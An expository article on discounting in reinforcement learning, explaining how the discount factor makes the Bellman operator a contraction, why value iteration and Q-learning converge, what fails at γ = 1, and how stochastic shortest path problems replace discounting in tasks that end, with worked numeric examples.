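# Discounting, Bellman contraction and convergence without a discount factor

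## What does a discount factor do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action. Each action also affects later rewards, so the agent's designer has to decide how much a reward now should count compared with one a hundred steps away. Designers usually do this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number from 0 to 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35.

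Richard Bellman, who developed much of the theory of multi-stage decisions in the 1950s, used discounted sums, as economists had before him to weigh future benefits. The discounted sum is still the most popular objective in reinforcement learning, as Dewanto and Gallagher note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021). It is popular partly because, with γ below 1, a short proof shows that the standard algorithms converge, meaning that their estimates settle on the right answer. At γ = 1 that proof no longer works, and any guarantee has to rely on facts about the environment instead.

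### The decision problem

Theorists model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, which together determine the expected reward r(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. Given s and a, earlier states and actions don't affect either quantity. In a data centre's cooling system, for instance, the state might be the current temperatures and workloads, the action a fan speed, and the reward the negative of the electricity bill.

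A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in each state. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. Under a given policy the MDP produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return is their weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The rewards usually depend partly on chance, so the aim is to maximize the expected value of G. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when γ = 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it arrives.

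Whether γ = 1 makes sense depends on whether the task ends. A game of chess ends, and so does a run through a maze if the agent finds the exit. The return is then a sum of finitely many rewards, so it is finite without a discount factor. A common convention is to treat the end as a special state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so that the same infinite sum covers tasks that end and tasks that don't. Some tasks have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

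In a task of this second sort, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. A policy that earns +1 on every step has a total of T after T steps, and one that earns +2 on every step has a total of 2T. The second policy is clearly better, but both totals go to infinity as T grows. Dewanto and Gallagher allow no comparison between infinite values, so the sum can't be used to rank the two policies.

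Discounting repairs this. If every step pays 1, the discounted return is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ),

which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The stream that pays 2 per step is worth exactly twice as much, so the ranking comes back. More generally, if no reward exceeds 1 in size, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ) in size. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as the idea behind the discount factor: the paper says that it serves to prevent infinite state values.

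The quantity 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards matter, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) uses it to measure how much computation a discounted problem needs. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, but the rewards after the first ten still carry about 35% of the total weight.

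### Two loops

A small example from Naik and colleagues shows how γ can affect a choice. In a task that never ends, an agent at a junction can go left or right. Each action starts a five-step loop back to the junction, with no other choices along the way. The left loop gives a reward of +1 on its first step, the right loop gives +2 on its last, and all other rewards are zero.

From the junction, one trip round the left loop is worth 1. One trip round the right loop is worth 2γ⁴, because its +2 arrives four steps later than the left loop's +1. Both trips return the agent to the junction after five steps, so later rewards are worth the same either way and don't affect the comparison. The right loop is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ > (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.841.

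An agent that repeats the same loop forever collects its reward every five steps, each discounted by a further factor of γ⁵. The total discounted reward is therefore 1/(1−γ⁵) for the left loop and 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵) for the right loop.

| γ | Effective horizon | Left for ever | Right for ever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 1.49 | 1.22 | left |
| 0.841 | about 6.3 steps | 1.73 | 1.73 | a tie |
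| 0.9 | 10 steps | 2.44 | 3.20 | right |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 20.40 | 39.20 | right |

At γ = 0.8 the effective horizon is as long as the loop, but left still has the higher discounted return. The +2 reward falls within the horizon, but discounting reduces its value to 0.82.

Without discounting, both policies have an infinite total reward, but the left loop earns 1 every five steps, or 0.2 per step, while the right loop earns 0.4 per step. The average reward per step is the main alternative to the discounted sum in tasks that never end. By this measure, the right loop is twice as good. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) describes the average-reward case as more challenging than the discounted case, since the analysis has to track two quantities for each policy instead of one.

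The threshold of 0.841 is specific to these loops. If both were a hundred steps long, with the +2 still on the last step, the threshold would be about 0.993, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would go left. A similar example in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* has a threshold of about 0.803. A designer who wants the higher average therefore has to know something about the delays in the environment before picking γ.

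### Values and the Bellman equation

The standard way to compare policies without adding up infinite reward streams one at a time is to assign a number to each state. The value function of a policy π, Vπ(s), is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function, Qπ(s, a), is the expected discounted return when the agent starts in state s, takes action a, even if π would choose differently, and follows π from then on. Q carries a little more information than V because it also gives the expected return from departing from the policy for one step.

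Both rest on a simple fact about the return. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

and the bracket is just the return as seen from the next step. The value of a state is therefore the reward on the way out of it plus γ times the value of wherever the agent lands. For a policy that picks one definite action π(s) in each state, this is the Bellman equation:

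Vπ(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. There is one such equation for each state. An infinite sum has turned into a finite set of linear equations, which a computer can solve directly.

The agent is after the best policy, so let V∗(s) be the largest value that any policy achieves from s, and Q∗(s, a) the same for action values. It is not obvious that a single policy could reach the maximum in every state at once, since a policy that is good in one place might be poor in another. In a finite discounted MDP one always exists, and Chi and colleagues note that it can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state. Its values obey a version of the Bellman equation with a maximum in it:

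V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ].

The right-hand side makes sense for any guess V at the values, right or wrong. Read in this way it is a map, the Bellman operator T, which takes one list of guessed values and returns another:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The optimal values V∗ are a fixed point of T: apply the operator to them and they come back unchanged. Action values have an operator of the same form, with Q∗ as its fixed point:

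(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Following the equation once around each loop gives V∗ = max(1, 2γ⁴) + γ⁵V∗ at the junction. Its solution is the larger of the two entries in each row of the table.

An agent that knows V∗ or Q∗ can act well without further planning. In each state, it picks the action with the largest Q∗(s, a). Researchers call this choice greedy because it uses only the values for the current state. The agent loses nothing by choosing this way, since those values already account for later rewards.

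### Three ways to find the best policy

Value iteration starts from any guess V₀, often all zeros, and applies the Bellman operator again and again:

Vₖ₊₁ = TVₖ.

Each application is a sweep through all the states, and each sweep carries the effect of a reward back one more step, multiplied by γ. In the two-loop example with γ = 0.9 and a start from zero, the first sweep gives the junction a value of 1, from the left loop, and gives a value of 2 to the last state of the right loop, just before the payment. The second sweep gives 1.8 to the state before that, the third gives 1.62 to the state one step further back, and the fourth gives 1.458 to the next. The +2 reaches the junction only on the fifth sweep, as 1.31 against 1 for the left loop, and the greedy choice changes from left to right.

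Policy iteration works on policies directly. Ronald Howard invented it while improving the mailing of catalogues for the retailer Sears. Each round has two parts. The first solves the Bellman equation of the current policy πₖ, which gives its action values. The second makes the policy greedy with respect to those values:

πₖ₊₁(s) = the action a that maximises Qπₖ(s, a).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the starting policy always goes left, which is worth 2.44 at the junction. Taking the right loop once and then going left for ever is worth more, 1.31 + 0.59 × 2.44 ≈ 2.75, so the policy switches to right. Going right for ever is worth 3.20, and a single detour to the left would lower that to 2.89, so the policy stays the same and the algorithm stops. In a finite discounted MDP the algorithm always stops eventually, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round improves the policy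 until no improvement is possible.

Both methods need to know the transition probabilities and the rewards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts one number at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

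Here α is a step size between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the bracket form a new estimate of the action's value, based on one observed reward and the current estimate of the next state's value. The whole bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way toward the new one. On average, the new estimate equals the Bellman operator's output, so Q-learning is a noisy form of value iteration that updates one state-action pair at a time. For its estimates to converge to Q∗, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state, and the step sizes have to shrink at a suitable rate.

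### Objective and proof device

The same γ appears in the return, where it determines which policy is best, and in the update rules, where it determines whether and how quickly the algorithms find that policy. A value that suits one of these roles may not suit the other.

In its first role, γ is part of the objective. An agent with γ = 0.8 that circles the left loop forever has correctly solved the problem it was given. Naik and colleagues stress that for algorithms that act greedily on discounted values, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". Sometimes γ comes from the environment. Dewanto and Gallagher mention the falling value of money and the chance that something outside the agent's control stops the process, such as an engine failure or a person switching the robot off. They distinguish these cases from an artificial discount factor, which a designer adds to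 an environment that has no discounting of its own. If the process halts with probability 1−γ at every step, a reward t steps ahead arrives with probability γᵗ, and the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to the halt.

The second role of γ is to guarantee convergence. When γ is below 1, the Bellman operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was, whatever the environment. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges, and the guaranteed rate is faster when γ is smaller.

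The two loops show how these roles can conflict. A designer who cares about the long-run average but sets γ = 0.8 for fast convergence gets an agent that earns 0.2 per step instead of the available 0.4. Raising γ above 0.841 makes the agent choose the better loop but weakens the guarantee on how fast the algorithm converges. According to *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, almost all studies use a γ very close to 1.

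## Why does discounting guarantee convergence?

Value iteration converges to the optimal values V∗ even from a badly wrong guess, and without knowing V∗ in advance, because the Bellman operator is a contraction when the discount factor γ is below 1. Applying the operator leaves V∗ unchanged and moves every other guess closer to it.

To make this precise, let the distance between two guesses V and W be the largest gap between them in any state:

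‖V − W‖ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|.

Mathematicians call this the sup norm of V − W. If two guesses differ by 3 in one state and by less everywhere else, they are 3 apart. The Bellman operator T is a contraction in this norm, with factor γ:

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖ for all V and W.

### The contraction proof

Let d be the distance ‖V − W‖. Fix a state s, and for each action a write down the quantity that T maximizes, once with each guess:

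f(a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),
g(a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves

f(a) − g(a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − W(s′)].

Every difference in the square brackets lies between −d and d. The probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these differences and also lies between −d and d. So |f(a) − g(a)| ≤ γd for every action.

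The proof could stop here for a fixed policy, since each state has only one action to consider. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the fixed-policy operator is linear apart from the added reward, so the result follows from matrix algebra. The operator with a maximum is neither linear nor differentiable, so it needs a separate argument.

The difficulty is that V and W may favour different actions. Let a∗ be the best action according to V, so that (TV)(s) = f(a∗). The maximum of g is at least g(a∗), so (TW)(s) ≥ g(a∗). Therefore

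(TV)(s) − (TW)(s) ≤ f(a∗) − g(a∗) ≤ γd.

Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction. The difference between two maxima is never more than the largest difference for any single action. For example, suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3 under one guess and 4 and 4.5 under the other. The maxima are 5 and 4.5, which differ by 0.5, while the values of the second action differ by 1.5. Since s could be any state, the largest gap after a sweep is at most γd, which completes the proof. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same inequality for action values, with the two steps in the opposite order because the maximum there is inside the average.

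The argument works for any number of states and any rewards and probabilities. No factor smaller than γ would work in general, because if W is V with a constant c added in every state, each f(a) differs from the corresponding g(a) by exactly γc, and so TV and TW also differ by exactly γc.

### Blackwell's two conditions

In 1965 the statistician David Blackwell published two conditions that together make an operator a contraction. One is monotonicity: if V ≤ W in every state, then TV ≤ TW in every state. The other, which economists usually call discounting, requires a fixed γ below 1 such that

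T(V + c) ≤ TV + γc

for every guess V and every constant c ≥ 0. Here V + c means V with c added in every state.

If V and W are a distance d apart, then V ≤ W + d in every state. Monotonicity gives TV ≤ T(W + d), and discounting gives T(W + d) ≤ TW + γd, so TV exceeds TW by at most γd in any state. The same argument with V and W swapped shows that TW exceeds TV by at most γd, so TV and TW are at most γd apart.

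Blackwell's conditions are often easier to check than the contraction itself, and they apply well beyond MDPs. In *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2022) lists discounted problems against an opponent who picks the worst possible disturbance, and discounted zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In both, raising future values never lowers present values, and raising all future values by a constant c raises present values by γc.

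Some of the theory began with games of this kind, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as stochastic games. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley gave the first proof that both players in the zero-sum version have stationary strategies from which neither gains by deviating. Bertsekas credits Eric Denardo with first developing the general theory of dynamic programming from the contraction property in 1967.

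### From contraction to convergence

A theorem that Stefan Banach stated in 1922 connects shrinking distances to a solution. Suppose a map multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below 1, and the space it acts on is complete, which roughly means it has no holes. Then the map has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

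The fixed point is unique. Suppose V and W are both fixed points, at distance d. Applying T leaves them d apart, but it also brings them within γd of each other, so d ≤ γd. Since γ < 1, d must be 0.

To show that a fixed point exists, let δ be the distance between the starting guess and the result of the first sweep. The next sweep changes the guess by at most γδ, the one after that by at most γ²δ, and so on. After k sweeps, all the remaining changes add up to at most γᵏδ/(1−γ), which goes to zero, so the guesses get arbitrarily close to one another. If the set of possible guesses is complete, they must then converge to a point in it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example of a set that isn't complete. Halving is a contraction on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but repeated halving converges to 0, which isn't in the set. This can't happen with lists of real numbers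 of a fixed finite length, because the set of all such lists is complete.

The guarantee also depends on the factor being fixed. For x ≥ 1, the map that sends x to x + 1/x brings any two different numbers strictly closer together, but it has no fixed point because it always adds something. The shrinkage weakens as the numbers grow, so no single factor below 1 covers every pair.

For a finite discounted MDP, Banach's theorem means that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so anyone who finds a solution has found V∗. It also means that value iteration gets there from any starting guess, at a geometric rate:

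‖Vₖ − V∗‖ ≤ γᵏ‖V₀ − V∗‖.

Chen and colleagues state the same bound for the action values in policy iteration, with k counting rounds instead of sweeps.

### The price of patience

The bound makes it easy to work out how many sweeps are enough. To cut the initial error to 1% of its size, γᵏ has to fall to 0.01. That takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Each extra 9 multiplies the guaranteed number by about ten, as it does the effective horizon. Chen and colleagues give the general limit: cutting the error from ‖V₀ − V∗‖ to ε takes no more than

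(1/(1−γ)) × log(‖V₀ − V∗‖/ε)

sweeps. The number of states and actions doesn't appear in this formula, although each sweep costs more when there are more of them.

These are worst-case figures, and real runs can converge faster. In the two-loop example with γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero, the largest error is initially 4.88, in the last state of the right loop. The first three sweeps reduce the largest error to 4.40, 3.96 and 3.56, each exactly 0.9 times the one before. The fourth reduces it to 2.20, well below the guaranteed bound, because the largest error would now be at the junction, where the left loop already provides a value of 1. The greedy choice at the junction is correct from the fifth sweep on, long before the 44th.

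In practice nobody can compute ‖Vₖ − V∗‖ without knowing V∗. The contraction provides a substitute. Let δ now be the change that one more sweep would make to the current guess V, that is, ‖TV − V‖. The distance from V to V∗ is at most the distance from V to TV plus the distance from TV to V∗, so it is at most δ + γ‖V − V∗‖. Rearranging gives

‖V − V∗‖ ≤ δ/(1−γ).

A program can therefore stop when the largest change in a sweep falls below a threshold. For the same accuracy, that threshold must be smaller when γ is higher. A largest change of 0.01 guarantees that the values are within 0.1 of the true values at γ = 0.9, but only within 10 at γ = 0.999.

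### Acting on values that are slightly wrong

An agent needs good actions more than it needs exact values. When the states are too numerous to list, the agent has to approximate the values, often with a neural network, and some error remains however long the program runs. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors of this kind could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. For discounted problems they could not. If the approximate values are within ε of V∗ in every state, a policy that acts greedily on them loses at most

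2γε/(1−γ)

compared with the best policy, from any starting state. Bertsekas had published a similar bound in 1987, which was looser by a factor of γ.

Let L be the greedy policy's loss in the state where it loses most. Suppose the best action there is a, but the greedy policy picks b. Then b must look at least as good as a under the approximate values. An error of ε in the next state's value changes an action's estimated value by at most γε, so the estimate for a may be too low by up to γε and the estimate for b too high by up to γε. The true advantage of a over b is therefore at most 2γε. From the next state, the greedy policy again loses at most L, and discounting multiplies that loss by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

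With ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, 19.8 at γ = 0.99 and 199.8 at γ = 0.999. The returns grow too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, 100 or 1,000, so the bound is 18% to 20% of it in all three cases. Singh and Yee interpret the bound as a loss per step of about twice the approximation error. Reaching a given ε, however, gets harder as γ approaches 1. Combining the stopping rule with the loss bound gives 2γδ/(1−γ)², where 1−γ is squared. To guarantee a total loss below 1, a program can stop when a sweep changes the values by less than about 0.0056 at γ = 0.9, but the change must be below 0.00005 at γ = 0.99.

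For an agent that acts greedily on approximate action values, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), without the γ in the numerator. The agent compares these values directly, so their errors aren't discounted first.

Singh and Yee warn that a policy with a small loss can still fail at its task. Suppose that an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much and counts as almost optimal by the discounted measure. A low γ makes all of these guarantees tighter, but it can do so by reducing the measured loss from failure.

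### Learning from samples

Q-learning follows the Bellman operator only on average, but the contraction still does most of the work in its convergence proof.

Suppose every entry of Q is within D of its correct value in Q∗. Because Q∗ is a fixed point of T and T is a contraction, (TQ)(s, a) is within γD of Q∗(s, a). Apart from the noise, each update therefore moves its entry toward a value within γD of the correct one. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the noise averages out, and once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, every error is at most slightly more than γD. Repeating the argument with this smaller bound shows that the errors converge to zero.

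The sup norm suits this argument because it treats each entry separately, and an entry that the agent hasn't updated for a while is no further from its target than it was before. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved convergence in 1992 with a construction specific to Q-learning. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, derived convergence under broader conditions from general results on noisy iterative algorithms that update their entries at different times. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh published a similar proof the same year. Yeh (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Learning with State-Action-Dependent Discounting*, observes that the conventional proofs rely on a discount factor strictly below 1 to make the operator contract.

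### What fails at γ = 1

Setting γ = 1 in the contraction proof leaves every step valid, but the conclusion is now only

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ ‖V − W‖.

Without discounting, the Bellman operator is non-expansive, meaning that a sweep can't increase the distance between two guesses but may not reduce it. If two guesses differ by the same constant c in every state, they still differ by c after any number of sweeps. The operator still satisfies Blackwell's monotonicity condition, but not his discounting condition.

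One state is enough to show the damage. Suppose that it has a single action, which leads back to the same state with reward 1. The Bellman equation is

V = 1 + V,

which has no finite solution. Value iteration from zero produces 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever.

If the reward is 0 instead, the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves. The agent's true total reward is 0, but value iteration stops immediately at whatever value it started from, so a program that starts from 7 stays at 7. With any γ below 1, the equation becomes V = γV, and its only solution is 0.

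With two states and no discounting, the values can also cycle without settling or growing. If each state leads to the other with reward 0, every sweep swaps their values, so a guess of 0 and 1 becomes 1 and 0, then 0 and 1 again.

It would be wrong to conclude that value iteration needs a contraction. Take one state with two actions and no discounting. Waiting gives a reward of −1 and leads back to the same state, while leaving gives −5 and ends the task. The operator is

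TV = max(−1 + V, −5).

The operator's only fixed point is −5. From a guess of 100, value iteration goes down by 1 per sweep and reaches −5 after 105 sweeps. From −100 it gets there in one. It reaches the right answer from any start, yet the operator is not a contraction, because the guesses 100 and 99 become 99 and 98, which are just as far apart. Changing the norm doesn't make it one, since every norm on a single number is a multiple of the absolute value. Convergence therefore has no guaranteed geometric rate, and a worse starting guess can need proportionally more sweeps.

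Bertsekas describes a class of undiscounted tasks with an end state in which the Bellman operator may not contract in any norm, yet value iteration still converges from every start. (If every policy is sure to end the task, the operator does contract, in a weighted sup norm.) Without such structure, monotonicity alone gives much weaker results: the Bellman equation may have several solutions, value iteration may work from only some starting guesses, and policy iteration may fail altogether. The recent second volume of a dynamic programming textbook from QuantEcon, a computational economics project, nevertheless starts from monotonicity. It replaces contraction with assumptions about order, on the grounds that operators for fixed policies nearly always preserve order even when they don't contract.

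### Discount factors that vary

The convergence proof also doesn't need γ to be the same in every state. Suppose the discount factor alternates between 1.1 and 0.8. One sweep can now increase the distance between two guesses by 10%, but the factors over any two steps multiply to 0.88, so two sweeps together always shrink the distance.

Discount factors above 1 can arise in economics because economists often set the factor to 1/(1 + i), where i is the real interest rate, which is sometimes negative. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, Stachurski and Zhang (2019) let the factor depend on a state that evolves at random, outside the agent's control. They allow individual factors to exceed 1 but require that, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the first n factors is below 1 from every starting state. They call this condition eventual discounting. Under this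 condition, with bounded rewards and some continuity requirements that finite problems meet automatically, they prove that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, that an optimal policy exists, and that value iteration and policy iteration both converge.

The proof is the same as before, except that it treats several sweeps as one step. In a finite problem, let L be the matrix whose entries are each state's discount factor times the probability of moving from that state to another. After one sweep, the gap between two guesses is, state by state, at most L times the old gap, and after k sweeps it is at most Lᵏ times the original gap. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that this bound guarantees convergence if the spectral radius of L, the largest size among its eigenvalues, is below 1, because Lᵏ then goes to zero and some number of sweeps taken together is a contraction.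 Toda (2021), in *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting*, gets a similar result in a single step by measuring distance with a list of numbers instead of one. Yeh, in *Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting* (2024), shows that the operator also contracts at every sweep under a suitable weighted sup norm.

Stachurski and Zhang apply the test to a 2011 model of government spending by Lawrence Christiano and colleagues. The discount factor starts at 1.02, stays there with probability p each period, and otherwise drops permanently to a value below 1. The condition holds when 1.02p < 1, so p must be below about 0.98. The model uses values up to 0.82. How long the expected product takes to fall below 1 depends on the lower factor. If that factor is 0.99 and p = 0.82, for example, the expected product rises to about 1.06 after six periods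 and first falls below 1 after 17.

It isn't enough for the factor to be below 1 on average, because high values may come in long runs. In one set of calculations, Stachurski and Zhang let the logarithm of the factor drift randomly around −0.05, which puts the average factor near 0.95. When 0.92 of each period's deviation carries over to the next, the spectral radius is 0.981 and the condition holds. Raising that share to 0.94, with everything else the same, increases the spectral radius to 1.006, and the condition fails.

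Yeh proves that Q-learning also converges in finite MDPs whose discount factors depend on the state and action and sometimes exceed 1, as long as eventual discounting holds under every policy and the usual conditions on step sizes and visits are met. A constant factor b satisfies eventual discounting only if b < 1, since the product of n factors is bⁿ. At b = 1 the product stays at 1, so any shrinkage must come from how the task ends.

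## What replaces discounting in tasks that end?

In a task that is sure to end, the chance of ending can replace the discount factor. Suppose the agent has at least a 10% chance of finishing within the next five steps, wherever it is and whatever it does. Errors in the values of later states then have less effect on the current state's value, because the agent may finish before reaching those states. Five sweeps of undiscounted value iteration therefore shrink the largest error to at most 90% of its original size.

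The standard model of tasks that end is the stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem. Eaton and Zadeh formulated it in 1962 as a pursuit problem, in which an agent has to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They treated the positions of pursuer and target as a single state, so catching the target meant reaching a fixed destination. Later authors called this model the first passage problem or transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its current name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991) and extended the theory to allow both positive and negative costs.

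### Proper and improper policies

In an ordinary shortest path problem, a driver chooses a road at each junction and wants the shortest route to a destination. In an SSP, the choice only fixes the odds of where the driver ends up next. The agent pays a cost c(s, a) for each action until it reaches a terminal state, where it stays at no further cost, and it tries to get there at the least expected total cost. A cost is a negative reward, so V(s) now stands for an expected total cost and the Bellman operator takes a minimum:

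(TV)(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The terminal state has value 0, so the sum can leave it out. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the action might end the task.

A stationary policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. With n non-terminal states, a policy is proper as long as it has some chance of reaching the terminal state from each of them. It can then do so in at most n steps, so there is some ρ > 0 such that, from every state, it finishes within n steps with probability at least ρ. The chance that it is still going after kn steps is at most (1−ρ)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

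### When every policy ends the task

In some tasks every policy is proper. A time limit guarantees this if the state includes the number of steps left. The Bellman operator is then a contraction, but in a weighted sup norm, which gives less weight to errors in states further from the end.

Let ξ(s) be the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish from s. With finitely many states and actions, this number is finite. An agent that takes action a and then delays the end as long as possible needs 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) steps on average. That can't be more than ξ(s), so for every action

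Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) ≤ ξ(s) − 1.

Now define the distance between two guesses V and W as

d = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)| / ξ(s).

The guesses differ by at most dξ(s′) in any state s′. For a fixed action, the costs cancel, and the two quantities that T minimizes differ by at most Σ P(s′ | s, a) dξ(s′), which is at most d(ξ(s) − 1). As with maxima, the difference between two minima is never more than the largest difference for a single action. So TV and TW also differ by at most d(ξ(s) − 1) in state s. Dividing by ξ(s) shows that a sweep multiplies the distance by at most

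κ = max over s of (ξ(s) − 1)/ξ(s),

which is below 1. The state with the longest expected delay determines κ. If the longest delay is 100 steps, κ is 0.99.

For example, suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 ends the task with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads back to state 1. Then ξ(1) = 1 + ξ(2) and ξ(2) = 1 + ξ(1)/2, which gives ξ(1) = 4 and ξ(2) = 3. The factor κ is the larger of 3/4 and 2/3, which is 3/4.

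In this example, one sweep may not shrink the plain sup-norm distance between two guesses. If the guesses differ by 1 in both states, after a sweep they differ by 1/2 in state 2 but still by 1 in state 1, because state 1's new gap is state 2's old one. The weighted distance does fall, from 1/3 to 1/4. A second sweep brings both gaps down to 1/2. Over many sweeps, the gaps are multiplied by about 0.71 per sweep on average, so they shrink slightly faster than κ guarantees.

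Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, traces the contraction result to Veinott, who credited it to A. J. Hoffman. Other proofs use other weights. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, works through one by Tseng that sorts the states into layers. The first layer holds the states where every action has some chance of ending the task at once. Each later layer holds the remaining states where every action has some chance of reaching an earlier layer or the end. If there are r layers and η is the smallest positive transition probability, the proof gives a factor of

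(1 − η^(2r−1)) / (1 − η^(2r)).

In the two-state example, η = 1/2 and r = 2, so this is 14/15, a much weaker guarantee than 3/4. Its advantage is that it doesn't require working out the expected delays first.

Finding ξ means solving another MDP of the same size, in which the agent earns 1 for every step before the end. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, explains how to use the largest ξ, the longest expected delay, to bound the error and decide when to stop. If a further sweep would change no value by more than δ, the error in every value is at most δ times the largest ξ. In the two-state example, if the largest change is 0.01, the error is at most 0.04.

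These results can fail if the agent has infinitely many actions, even when every policy is proper. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, cite the classic example of a blackmailer. At each step the blackmailer demands and receives an amount u, where 0 < u ≤ 1, and the payments then stop for good with probability u². A fixed demand of u lasts 1/u² steps on average and brings in 1/u in total. A smaller demand always brings in more, so no fixed demand is best. The expected number of steps has no maximum either, so the proof has no weight to use. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis rule out such cases by requiring the set of actions to be compact (roughly, bounded and containing its limits), along with some continuity conditions. Any finite set of actions meets these requirements.

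### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor γ is equivalent to a probability 1−γ of halting at every step, so any discounted problem is also an SSP, with the halt as its terminal state. Every policy is then proper, because the process eventually stops whatever the agent does.

The expected delay is the same in every state and satisfies ξ = 1 + γξ, so ξ = 1/(1−γ). The contraction factor is

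(ξ − 1)/ξ = 1 − (1−γ) = γ.

When all the weights are equal, the weighted sup norm is the plain sup norm divided by a constant. The contraction proof and stopping rule for discounted problems are therefore special cases of those for stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), and the stopping rule's error bound becomes δ/(1−γ). The effective horizon is exactly the expected number of steps before the process stops.

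If every policy finishes within 100 steps on average, the undiscounted Bellman update has the same contraction factor as one discounted with γ = 0.99. The only loss comes from converting the weighted distance back into ordinary errors, which multiplies the bound by at most the ratio of the largest weight ξ to the smallest.

Discounting a task that already has its own end can do harm, because it in effect adds an artificial chance of stopping at each step. Hansen points out that under discounting, a policy that circles forever has a finite total cost, which may be lower than the cost of reaching the goal. Suppose that waiting costs 1 per step and leaving costs 20 once. Without discounting, waiting forever has an infinite cost, so the agent should leave. At γ = 0.9, which is equivalent to a 10% chance of stopping at each step, waiting forever costs only 10, so the agent never leaves. Leaving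 is the better choice only if γ is above 0.95.

### When some policies never finish

According to Hansen, it is often unrealistic to assume that every policy is proper. A robot that can reach a door can usually also drive in circles and never reach it. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis therefore assume only that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one state. On a road map, the driver must be able to reach the destination from every junction, and every loop must have positive length. The condition on improper policies holds automatically if every step before the end has a positive cost.

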